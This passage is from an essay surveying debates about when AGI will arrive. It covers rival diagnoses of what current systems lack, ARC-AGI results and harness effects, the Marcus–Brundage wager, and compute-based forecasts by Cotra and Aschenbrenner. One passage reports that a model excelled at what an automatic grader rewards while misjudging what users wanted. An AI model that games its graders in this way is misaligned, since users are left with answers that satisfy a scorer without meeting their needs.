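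LeCun has since begun to build what he described. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple pick-and-place tasks for robot arms in laboratories where it had never trained. He left Meta around the end of that year and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. That month he and several colleagues published LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million parameters that learns from raw pixels and plans in simple simulated environments. These results show that the design works on a small scale, but not yet that it can take AI further than language models can.

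LeCun's strict claim, that language models cannot learn enough about the physical world, now looks doubtful because one has made unexpected progress in robotics. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how users had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, slice cucumbers and paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Astra specified the exact positions of the gripper, a detail that earlier language models had left to specialised software, and it briefly outperformed purpose-built models on a robot-control benchmark. However, it paused for seconds before each movement, which is too slow for most physical work. LeCun's weaker claim, that language models are a poor way to learn about the physical world, is still open.

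### Other candidates for the missing ingredient

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks current systems lack symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and variables that apply to any case, including causal rules about what would happen if something changed. For example, a child who understands addition can add two numbers she has never seen together. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks instead learn patterns in their training examples and fail on cases that don't fit them. In a 2025 lecture reported by the trade publication R&D World, he called scaling laws mere observations, like Moore's Law, and gave examples of models that could not label the parts of an elephant. He favours hybrid systems, with separate parts for different kinds of thinking.

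Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputes that silly mistakes show a system is missing an essential faculty. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he suggests that people have no clean model of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. He gave Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who did only a little better than the language model. If he is right, the kind of learning current systems use might gradually produce sound reasoning.

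François Chollet, the engineer who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. With enough practice data, a developer can train a system to any level of skill at a known task, so a high score on that task is weak evidence of how the system will handle an unknown one.

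In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that a system that learns from human text and human ratings cannot get far beyond what people already know. They write that a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it. They want agents that learn from experience over long periods, using measurable results, such as a health adviser that follows a person's sleep and heart rate for months. As an example of what this can achieve, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning.

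R&D World presents Sutton's public praise of Marcus as a reversal, because Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had argued that general methods backed by more compute always win. But the praise is fairly consistent with the essay, which warned against building human knowledge into machines, since a model trained on human writing arguably contains more of that knowledge than any earlier system. Sutton still wants general learning methods at large scale, while Marcus wants built-in structure, so they agree only about language models.

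The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began to doubt that AGI was near after trying to use language models in his own work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play once and leave, with the teacher writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No set of notes would be good enough. He argued that models, unlike people, do not become useful at a job through months of correction. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. That October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly told Patel that models lacked continual learning, one of several gaps he expected to take about a decade to close.

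Each diagnosis predicts something different:

| Missing ingredient | What scaled-up present systems should keep doing | What would count against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| World model (LeCun) | Describe physical tasks well and carry out unfamiliar ones badly | A language model that controls robots in new places as well as a system with a learned world model |
| Symbolic reasoning (Marcus) | Fail when a problem departs far enough from the training data, at any size | Steady accuracy on altered and unfamiliar problems |
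| Efficient skill learning (Chollet) | Need far more attempts than people at anything new | Human efficiency on tasks the developer could not prepare for |
| Experience (Silver and Sutton) | Level off near the best human work | Major discoveries by models trained mainly on human data |
| Continual learning (Patel, Karpathy) | Do a job about as well after six months as on the first day | A deployed system that improves at a job as an employee does |

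### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's prediction has been tested most directly, because he built a test himself, ARC-AGI. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only elementary ideas such as shape, number and symmetry. When the second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025, it was easy for people but almost impossible for AI. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that ordinary people averaged 60% and o3 scored 3.0%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced that the best entry in that year's public competition, run under tight limits on computing, reached 24% at $0.20 per task. By September 2026, OpenAI's own table of results included a score of about 95%.

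Much of the early progress came from what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops, in which a program proposes a solution to one puzzle, checks it against the example pairs, and uses the errors to revise it. Some competitive entries used networks with only 7 million parameters that had not been trained on other data. Few people would call such a network generally intelligent, so a good score can come from a method that suits these puzzles rather than from general intelligence.

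ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to solve in this way because it has no example pairs. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, discover what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on the number of actions, because a player who wins only after thousands of random moves has not learned efficiently. Under the rules at launch, an AI that needed more actions than the human baseline had its score for a level divided by the square of the ratio, so one that needed ten times as many earned 1%. The best model at launch scored 0.5%.

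Less than six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a run in which the same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. That harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories so that the model can keep using them.

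| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than in the first at full effort, and for less money. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect, which OpenAI found in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose listed score was 30.16%, though this is a software maker's report on its own product.

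The gap suggests that forgetting caused much of the models' apparent failure to learn. If Astra works out a rule on one move and then loses its reasoning, it has to work out the rule again or rely on a brief note. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests them under equal conditions. The widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% compares scores from different harnesses. The second harness is a reasonable choice for comparing models with people, because human players remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the plain interface.

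The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and machines. According to a post that a commenter copied to Hacker News, Chollet had expected a leading model to master the test in about a year, depending on how directly developers aimed at it. That condition matters because the action count covers only what happens inside the game, whereas his definition of intelligence also takes account of earlier experience, and Astra's training gave it far more experience than any person has had.

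ARC Prize declined to call the result AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games cover a small part of that range. Unlike most work, they have a fixed goal and always respond to the same action in the same way. The foundation had said at launch that mastering the test would not prove AGI, and it had said the same of the grid puzzles in an earlier Scientific American interview, *AI's Achilles Heel*.

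Both sides of the dispute over symbols can also find support in the games. Astra invented a shorthand for the objects and rules of each game and used it to record its plans. When ARC Prize let it run code in another setup, it wrote its own maze solver and then added modules for combat and moving guards. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, but added that the key question is how robust this ability is. The result supports his view that symbols are valuable. But if Astra learned to make them through ordinary training, the result also counts against the idea that researchers have to design that part separately. OpenAI has published too little about how the system works to show whether it did.

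### The Marcus–Brundage wager

Marcus has also put his doubts into a form that judges can settle. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, listed by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks are:

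- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
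- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Ten separate specialist systems would not count, although some tailoring is allowed. A task counts as feasible if it would take no more than about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has attempted it. The list leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because neither man wanted the result to depend on robot hardware. They later settled on 20 papers from different fields for the mathematical task, and the AI must translate all of them correctly.

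At these stakes, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's place would need to be more than 91% sure of winning to take the bet. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in early 2025. Much of their caution comes from the three tasks that call for a prize-winning book, screenplay or discovery, because Brundage needs one of them even if AI manages the other seven.

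The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, and evidence from 2026 bears on only some. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the puzzle half of the video-game task, though its games are far simpler than commercial ones. Several systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, but solving contest problems is different from translating published proofs. The same writer judged that AI could not yet produce a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best existing ones, a lower bar than a Pulitzer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on some easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years, but would reach 90% reliability only on tasks that take hours or days. The 90% figure is the relevant one because the wager requires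 reliable, bug-free code.

### Moved targets and missed gaps

Supporters of rapid progress complain that critics choose a new target whenever AI reaches the old one. Forrester, an American market-research firm, makes this complaint about Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It says he helped to write a definition of AGI and then shifted the argument to the ten tasks of the wager, some of which sound more like superintelligence. The dates support Marcus, since he and Brundage published the list in 2024 and drew it from challenges he had set earlier. But they agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A system could fail the three prize-level tasks, as nearly all people would, and still be AGI, so a win for Marcus would not show that current systems lack something essential.

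A milder version of the complaint applies to the ARC-AGI series. ARC Prize announced in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its position when Astra succeeded. However, it replaces each solved test with a harder one, so the series can provide evidence against AGI but never much evidence for it. The series is valuable for the specific predictions that come with each version, and the prediction about efficient learning failed.

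Critics answer that benchmarks don't measure what current systems lack. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that people who declare AGI on the strength of test scores confuse those scores with real-world flexibility. Some later experience supports him. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra's successor solved extremely hard problems and was good at producing what an automatic grader would reward, yet often misjudged what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is what one would expect if reinforcement learning mainly improves what a scorer can check.

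The answer works better for some proposed missing elements than for others. Chollet's claim was about learning new things efficiently, and ARC-AGI-3 measured exactly that in a small domain, so supporters of the claim can object only that the domain was too small. Silver and Sutton can reply that reinforcement learning, the remedy they propose, has driven much of the recent progress.

These tests barely affect the argument about continual learning, because none of them measures it. An ARC-AGI-3 game ends within one session. Forrester, which considers Astra an early form of AGI, concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run". Notes that an agent keeps in files and a longer memory for text both help, but they resemble the instructions in Patel's saxophone class. The more direct solution is to change the model's parameters as it works. However, training on new material tends to damage what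 the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A company would also have to check that each changed copy was still safe.

Researchers have made some progress on this. Google's Nested Learning project, published in November 2025, divides a network into parts that update at different speeds, so that fast parts can absorb new information while slow ones preserve the old. In January 2026 another group described self-distillation, in which a model first works with a demonstration and then trains itself to behave the same way without it. Their models learned several skills in succession with less forgetting than ordinary training causes. Both are research results on limited tasks. Patel asked to see a system that spends months in one job and ends up much better at it, and testing that would take months.

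## Forecasts from computing power

Some forecasters date the arrival of AGI by estimating how much compute is needed to train it and projecting when developers will be able to afford that much. The two best-known forecasts of this kind are Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report of 2020, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* of June 2024. Cotra's median date was near 2050, while Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued for about 2027. Both thought the scaling hypothesis was broadly right, and much of the gap between their dates comes from different estimates of how fast algorithms were improving.

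### From the brain to a training budget

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). She began with the brain, which has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Her central estimate was that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. She judged the AI designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

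To get from the size of a model to the cost of training it, she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to determine whether a change made the model better or worse. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of episodes of length H that training requires, where α is about 0.8. For example, 10^14 episodes of about nine hours (3 × 10^4 seconds) at 10^16 FLOP per second require 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

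The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer service calls can learn from feedback on each reply, so its horizon is short. Learning an unfamiliar profession may take months, and a developer training that ability directly would have to let the model attempt it many times. She therefore split the estimate for a brain-sized network into three cases and added three other anchors.

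| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
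| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the requirement is higher than any of these. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment over 10^16 seconds, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second). The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes, which then built large brains. She gave it little weight partly because of mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If the anchor were right, a model the size of a mouse's brain that learned new video games within minutes would have cost only about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had built one.

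### The lifetime anchor and GPT-4

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. If a person reaches peak productivity at about 32, or 10^9 seconds, then the brain has by that age performed

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 20 times what a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second would use in 32 years, yet GPT-4 could not do most adults' jobs. If 10^15 is the right figure for the brain, the training methods of that time got much less out of each operation than human learning does. But that figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A brain performing 10^17 FLOP per second would use 10^26 FLOP in 32 years, which is more than GPT-4's training used.

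Cotra never expected 10^24 to be enough, so the comparison does not refute the anchor as she used it. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played the video game StarCraft II for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies also start with evolved abilities, such as sensitivity to faces and language. By an adviser's rough comparison, manufactured things usually cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts. Cotra settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median of 1,000 times the anchor, or 10^27.

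She then lowered the odds of all requirements under 10^27 and ruled out those under 10^23, the compute used for AlphaStar, because a company would probably have built such a profitable system already if it took so little compute. This moved the median to 10^28, about 500 times GPT-4's training compute. It also removed nearly a third of the probability, which is one reason for the anchor's low weight.

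The brain is evidence that some way of learning works with 10^24 FLOP, given the right starting point, so GPT-4's failure does not show that this much computation could never be enough. But we can't infer from this comparison how long researchers would need to find that way of learning.

### When the requirement becomes affordable

The second half of the method projects how much computing power developers can buy. In Cotra's model, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, after which it can grow only as fast as that economy. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute that training requires.

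In a rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, a dollar buys about 10^20 FLOP by 2045 and the largest budget is about $440 billion, so a developer can afford about 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year from 2020, the requirement falls from 3 × 10^34 to about 4.2 × 10^31 FLOP by then, so it becomes affordable in about 2045. The lifetime anchor's requirement, with slower algorithmic progress, becomes affordable in about 2028.

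Repeating this for every anchor and the full range of possible requirements gives a probability for each year. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra summarised the 2020 result as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, gives almost 80% by 2100. These are probabilities that training will be affordable, which could happen some years before anyone succeeds at it.

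The result is sensitive to the assumptions about price and spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses estimates from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, as inputs to Cotra's model. With these inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. These forecasters evidently doubted the framework, or its estimates of the computing power required, far more than they disputed the price of chips.

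Cotra, by contrast, moved her own forecast earlier. In 2022 she put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. According to a summary of the update, she had set a lower bar for what counts as transformative, thought training on short tasks was more likely to be enough, and had seen AI advance faster than she expected. She still thought regulation and the need for enormous investment could delay it.

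### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's bound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary dialogues. In the first, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicts in 1988, from the computing power of the brain, that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computer programs use computation differently, so the amount a brain needs is little help in estimating the amount a program needs. He argued that if AGI arrives in 2040, its builders will use a method that nobody knew in 2021, and Cotra's figures for parameters and training episodes will not apply to it. He also pointed out that her median was 30 years away, the interval that AI forecasters always choose according to an old joke called Platt's Law.

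Holden Karnofsky had just defended a more modest use of Cotra's report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that nobody would build transformative AI through one huge exercise in trial and error, and that a lack of data or research might delay it even when compute was plentiful. But he argued that if developers could afford even that wasteful method by 2060, they would probably have found a cheaper one by then. Cotra projected that by 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and two in three by 2100.

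This reply answers the charge that Cotra assumed the wrong method, since a bound still holds if a method that needs less computing power comes first. But the reply works only if the method Cotra assumed would eventually succeed, which Yudkowsky also denied. He suspected that a GPT-style model of the size Cotra described would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to existing designs would probably work.

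Later systems have gone far beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky's view. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about GPT's exact design and training. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so nobody has tested the prediction as he made it.

The bound is also one-sided. Affordable brute force is a reason to expect transformative AI no later than some year, but it doesn't rule out a much earlier arrival. Karnofsky nevertheless used the report to argue against early dates as well as late ones. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, partly because tasks with long horizons seemed to need more compute than anyone would have by then. This part of his argument is less secure, and faster progress has since cast doubt on it.

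### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 forecasters could compare Cotra's inputs with five years of data. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 check, which used measurements from Epoch AI. Crox examined Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's version.

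Both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of compute. Their serious error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they had assumed. They also left out the growing length of training runs, which made a smaller difference. As a result, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with 3.6 in their models.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a 2020 study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not measure and improve a system that did not exist. Alexander cites later research in which the measured rate varied tenfold between tasks. It was lowest on easy tasks, where people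 had already found most of the savings, and recognising pictures at AlexNet's level had become an easy task.

A small error in the yearly growth rate compounds into a large one over a decade. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times higher. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes about 20 years from 2020, or longer if spending reaches a ceiling first, as it does in Cotra's model. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes less than 11 years. At that rate, the largest training runs by 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, past the lifetime anchor and within a factor of about 20 of the short-horizon anchor.

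Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model moved the date of AGI to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion and takes it as a sign that the framework was sound. This is weak confirmation, because the corrected model agrees only with other forecasts, not with an observed event. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that projecting compute was always easier than estimating how much AGI would require, and that Cotra got this requirement badly wrong. Alexander answers a similar criticism by noting that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the date. The date is therefore stable, but it could still be wrong. Until someone builds a system that meets the definition, neither side can check the estimated requirement against the real one.

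The error may also have arisen because Cotra revised her assumptions until the date seemed reasonable. She had little evidence for many of them, including the 1,000-fold adjustment to the lifetime anchor and the weights of all six anchors. A first result of 2030 would have looked outlandish in 2020, and might have led even a careful forecaster to change some of them. If so, a better figure for algorithms alone would not have corrected the forecast.

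The report's stated uncertainty was too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now treat as central. This was partly because Cotra used fixed rates for algorithmic progress and falling prices, as Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, noticed in 2022. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* keeps the framework but changes its inputs, and finds that 2025 to 2040 is the most likely period. Sarma and colleagues at RAND report that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. They want independent institutions to test the assumptions and track the results, as happens with climate models.

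### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner also projected compute, but without using biology. He asked how much effective compute had increased between two generations of AI, what difference the increase had made, and when another of the same size would come. He measured increases in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Because the logarithms of separate gains add up, he could combine the gains from chips, spending and algorithms into one total.

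He took as his baseline the progress between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which he likened to the difference between a preschool child and a bright secondary-school pupil. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency had each grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. He expected three to six more orders of magnitude over the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five, and therefore another improvement similar in size to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

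Aschenbrenner separately counted a further kind of gain, which he called "unhobbling". A model may have abilities that its users cannot get at because it has to answer at once, cannot use a computer, or has no information about the company it is working for. Letting it reason at length and giving it tools removes some of these limits. Aschenbrenner thought this would turn chatbots into a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that a firm could use much like an employee working from home. It would read the company's documents, exchange messages with colleagues, use ordinary software and work independently for weeks to complete a project. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, after which he expected AI-run research to speed up progress further.

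The argument has two weak points. First, the comparison of models with children of different ages is an impression, and it gives no reason why five more orders of magnitude should add as much as the previous five did. Second, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago, and his unhobbling term assumes that long inputs and better tools will mostly make up for this lack of context. Critics such as Patel dispute that assumption. If a worker needs to keep learning on the job, and this requires a new training method, more compute alone will not produce the remote worker on schedule.

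Similar dates were fairly common among people who build these systems. *The case for AGI by 2030* discusses forecasts by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and quotes a prediction of AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

Current measurements of growth are close to Aschenbrenner's. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind break it down as follows:

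- Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, a trend that has lasted six decades.
- Investment in computing hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year for the past decade.
- Algorithms need about three times less compute each year to reach a given level of performance.

Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which they round down to ten because each is uncertain. Some estimates put algorithmic progress on recent models as high as sixfold a year, which would double the total. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years, and they consider that possible by the end of the decade. They think it equally possible that present methods will reach their limits by then.

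### Why this decade would be decisive

Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI would probably come either within about a decade or much later, because much of the current growth comes from increases that can happen only once. A company can raise its largest training budget from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but not much further, because the budget would soon exceed what whole economies produce. Chip designers have made large gains by adapting processors to AI work, which they can also do only once. Algorithms improved quickly while the number of researchers was rising fast, but the supply of researchers is limited.

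Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly expected the growth of compute to start slowing around 2029. If it does, compute will pass through an unusually large share of the levels that AGI might require before about 2030.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that AGI needs between one and 10^12 times the effective compute of late 2026, and that the requirement is equally likely to fall in each of those 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The chance of reaching it in any year is then the number of OOMs gained that year divided by 12. If effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030 and doubles each year after that, it gains one OOM a year at first and log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, a year afterwards.

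| Year | Growth in that year | OOMs gained since 2026 | Chance of reaching AGI in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10× | 1.0 | 8.3% | 8% |
| 2030 | 10× | 4.0 | 8.3% | 33% |
| 2031 | 2× | 4.3 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 2035 | 2× | 5.5 | 2.5% | 46% |
| 2040 | 2× | 7.0 | 2.5% | 58% |
| 2050 | 2× | 10.0 | 2.5% | 84% |

If AGI has not arrived by the start of a given year, the chance that it arrives during that year drops by 70% after 2030, from 11% in 2030 to under 4% in 2031. The median arrival year is 2037, but it would be 2032 if tenfold growth continued.

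In the same table, two thirds of the probability falls after 2030, spread over a much longer period. The most likely individual years for reaching AGI are in the 2020s, but AGI more probably arrives later. The result also depends on assuming that each order of magnitude of compute is equally likely to be the one AGI requires. Someone who is confident that AGI needs a million times more compute than today should expect the 2020s to pass without it, even if compute grows quickly.

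The fall to twofold growth is a strong assumption. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at Genewein and colleagues' rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), and the yearly chance would fall only to about 5.4%. For growth to fall to twofold, algorithmic progress would also have to slow sharply, for instance to 1.4-fold a year, with hardware still improving at the same rate and spending rising with the economy.

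Algorithmic progress might also slow if growth in computing power slowed, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which would become scarcer. Alternatively, AI systems might take over enough of the research to keep progress going. The claim that this decade is decisive therefore depends more on algorithms than on the price of data centres, although the price is easier to observe.

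### Spending, power and chips in 2026

Two years after Aschenbrenner's essay, construction has kept close to his projections. He expected the largest AI cluster of about 2026 to draw one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Aschenbrenner also expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year, 77% more than in 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These plans include some spending unrelated to AI, but they leave out AI investment by other companies and governments.

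This growth also cannot last. Another four years of 77% annual growth would bring the four companies' spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of current annual US output. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the rate in Genewein and colleagues' estimate, it would reach $28 trillion, nearly all of that output. The money has to come from profits, loans and investors' savings, so growth will slow well before spending reaches that level unless AI enlarges the economy enough to pay for it.

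Electricity sets a similar limit. Aschenbrenner projected a single 100-gigawatt cluster for 2030, equal to about a fifth of American electricity production. Reaching that size from one gigawatt would require a hundredfold increase in four years, but power stations and transmission lines often take longer than that to plan and build. Developers can find the power more easily by spreading a training run over several sites, but the run still needs the same total.

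Chip supply had not levelled off by the summer of 2026. Fortune reported in August that the quarterly revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had risen 106% in a year to $96.2 billion. That is still slower than a 2.5-fold yearly increase, and part of the rise could have come from higher prices. Advanced chip factories take years to build, so if demand for AI work grows faster than companies can build them, compute could become more expensive for a time. The 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar would then shrink or reverse just as spending reached its ceiling.

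Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects the slowdown sooner. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He has argued that some recent gains were cheap only because they started from a low base. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, using ten times as much of it raises the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, the same increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

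If growth fell all the way from tenfold to twofold at the end of 2027, a harsher assumption than Ord's, the chance of AGI by 2030 in the simple model would drop from 33% to about 16%. The evidence from 2026 is not yet enough to choose between the two dates, because spending, power and chip sales were all still rising fast, which would be true both in the last year before a slowdown and in the middle of a long boom.

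## Gradual growth, a sudden jump or many services

A forecast based on computing power gives a date for AGI but doesn't describe the years before it. Those years could bring an obvious economic boom, or they could look ordinary until the last few months. AI researchers discuss this as part of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Three influential views date from 2018 to 2021. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, expected several years of accelerating growth before the most powerful systems arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of Cotra's forecast, expected little economic effect and then a sudden jump. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, expected general ability to arrive as a large collection of AI services, none of which would be an AGI by itself.

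### A test based on world output

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by length. In AI Impacts' summary of his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It was unclear what would count as the start or end of a takeoff. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

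At a steady growth rate g, output doubles in n years when

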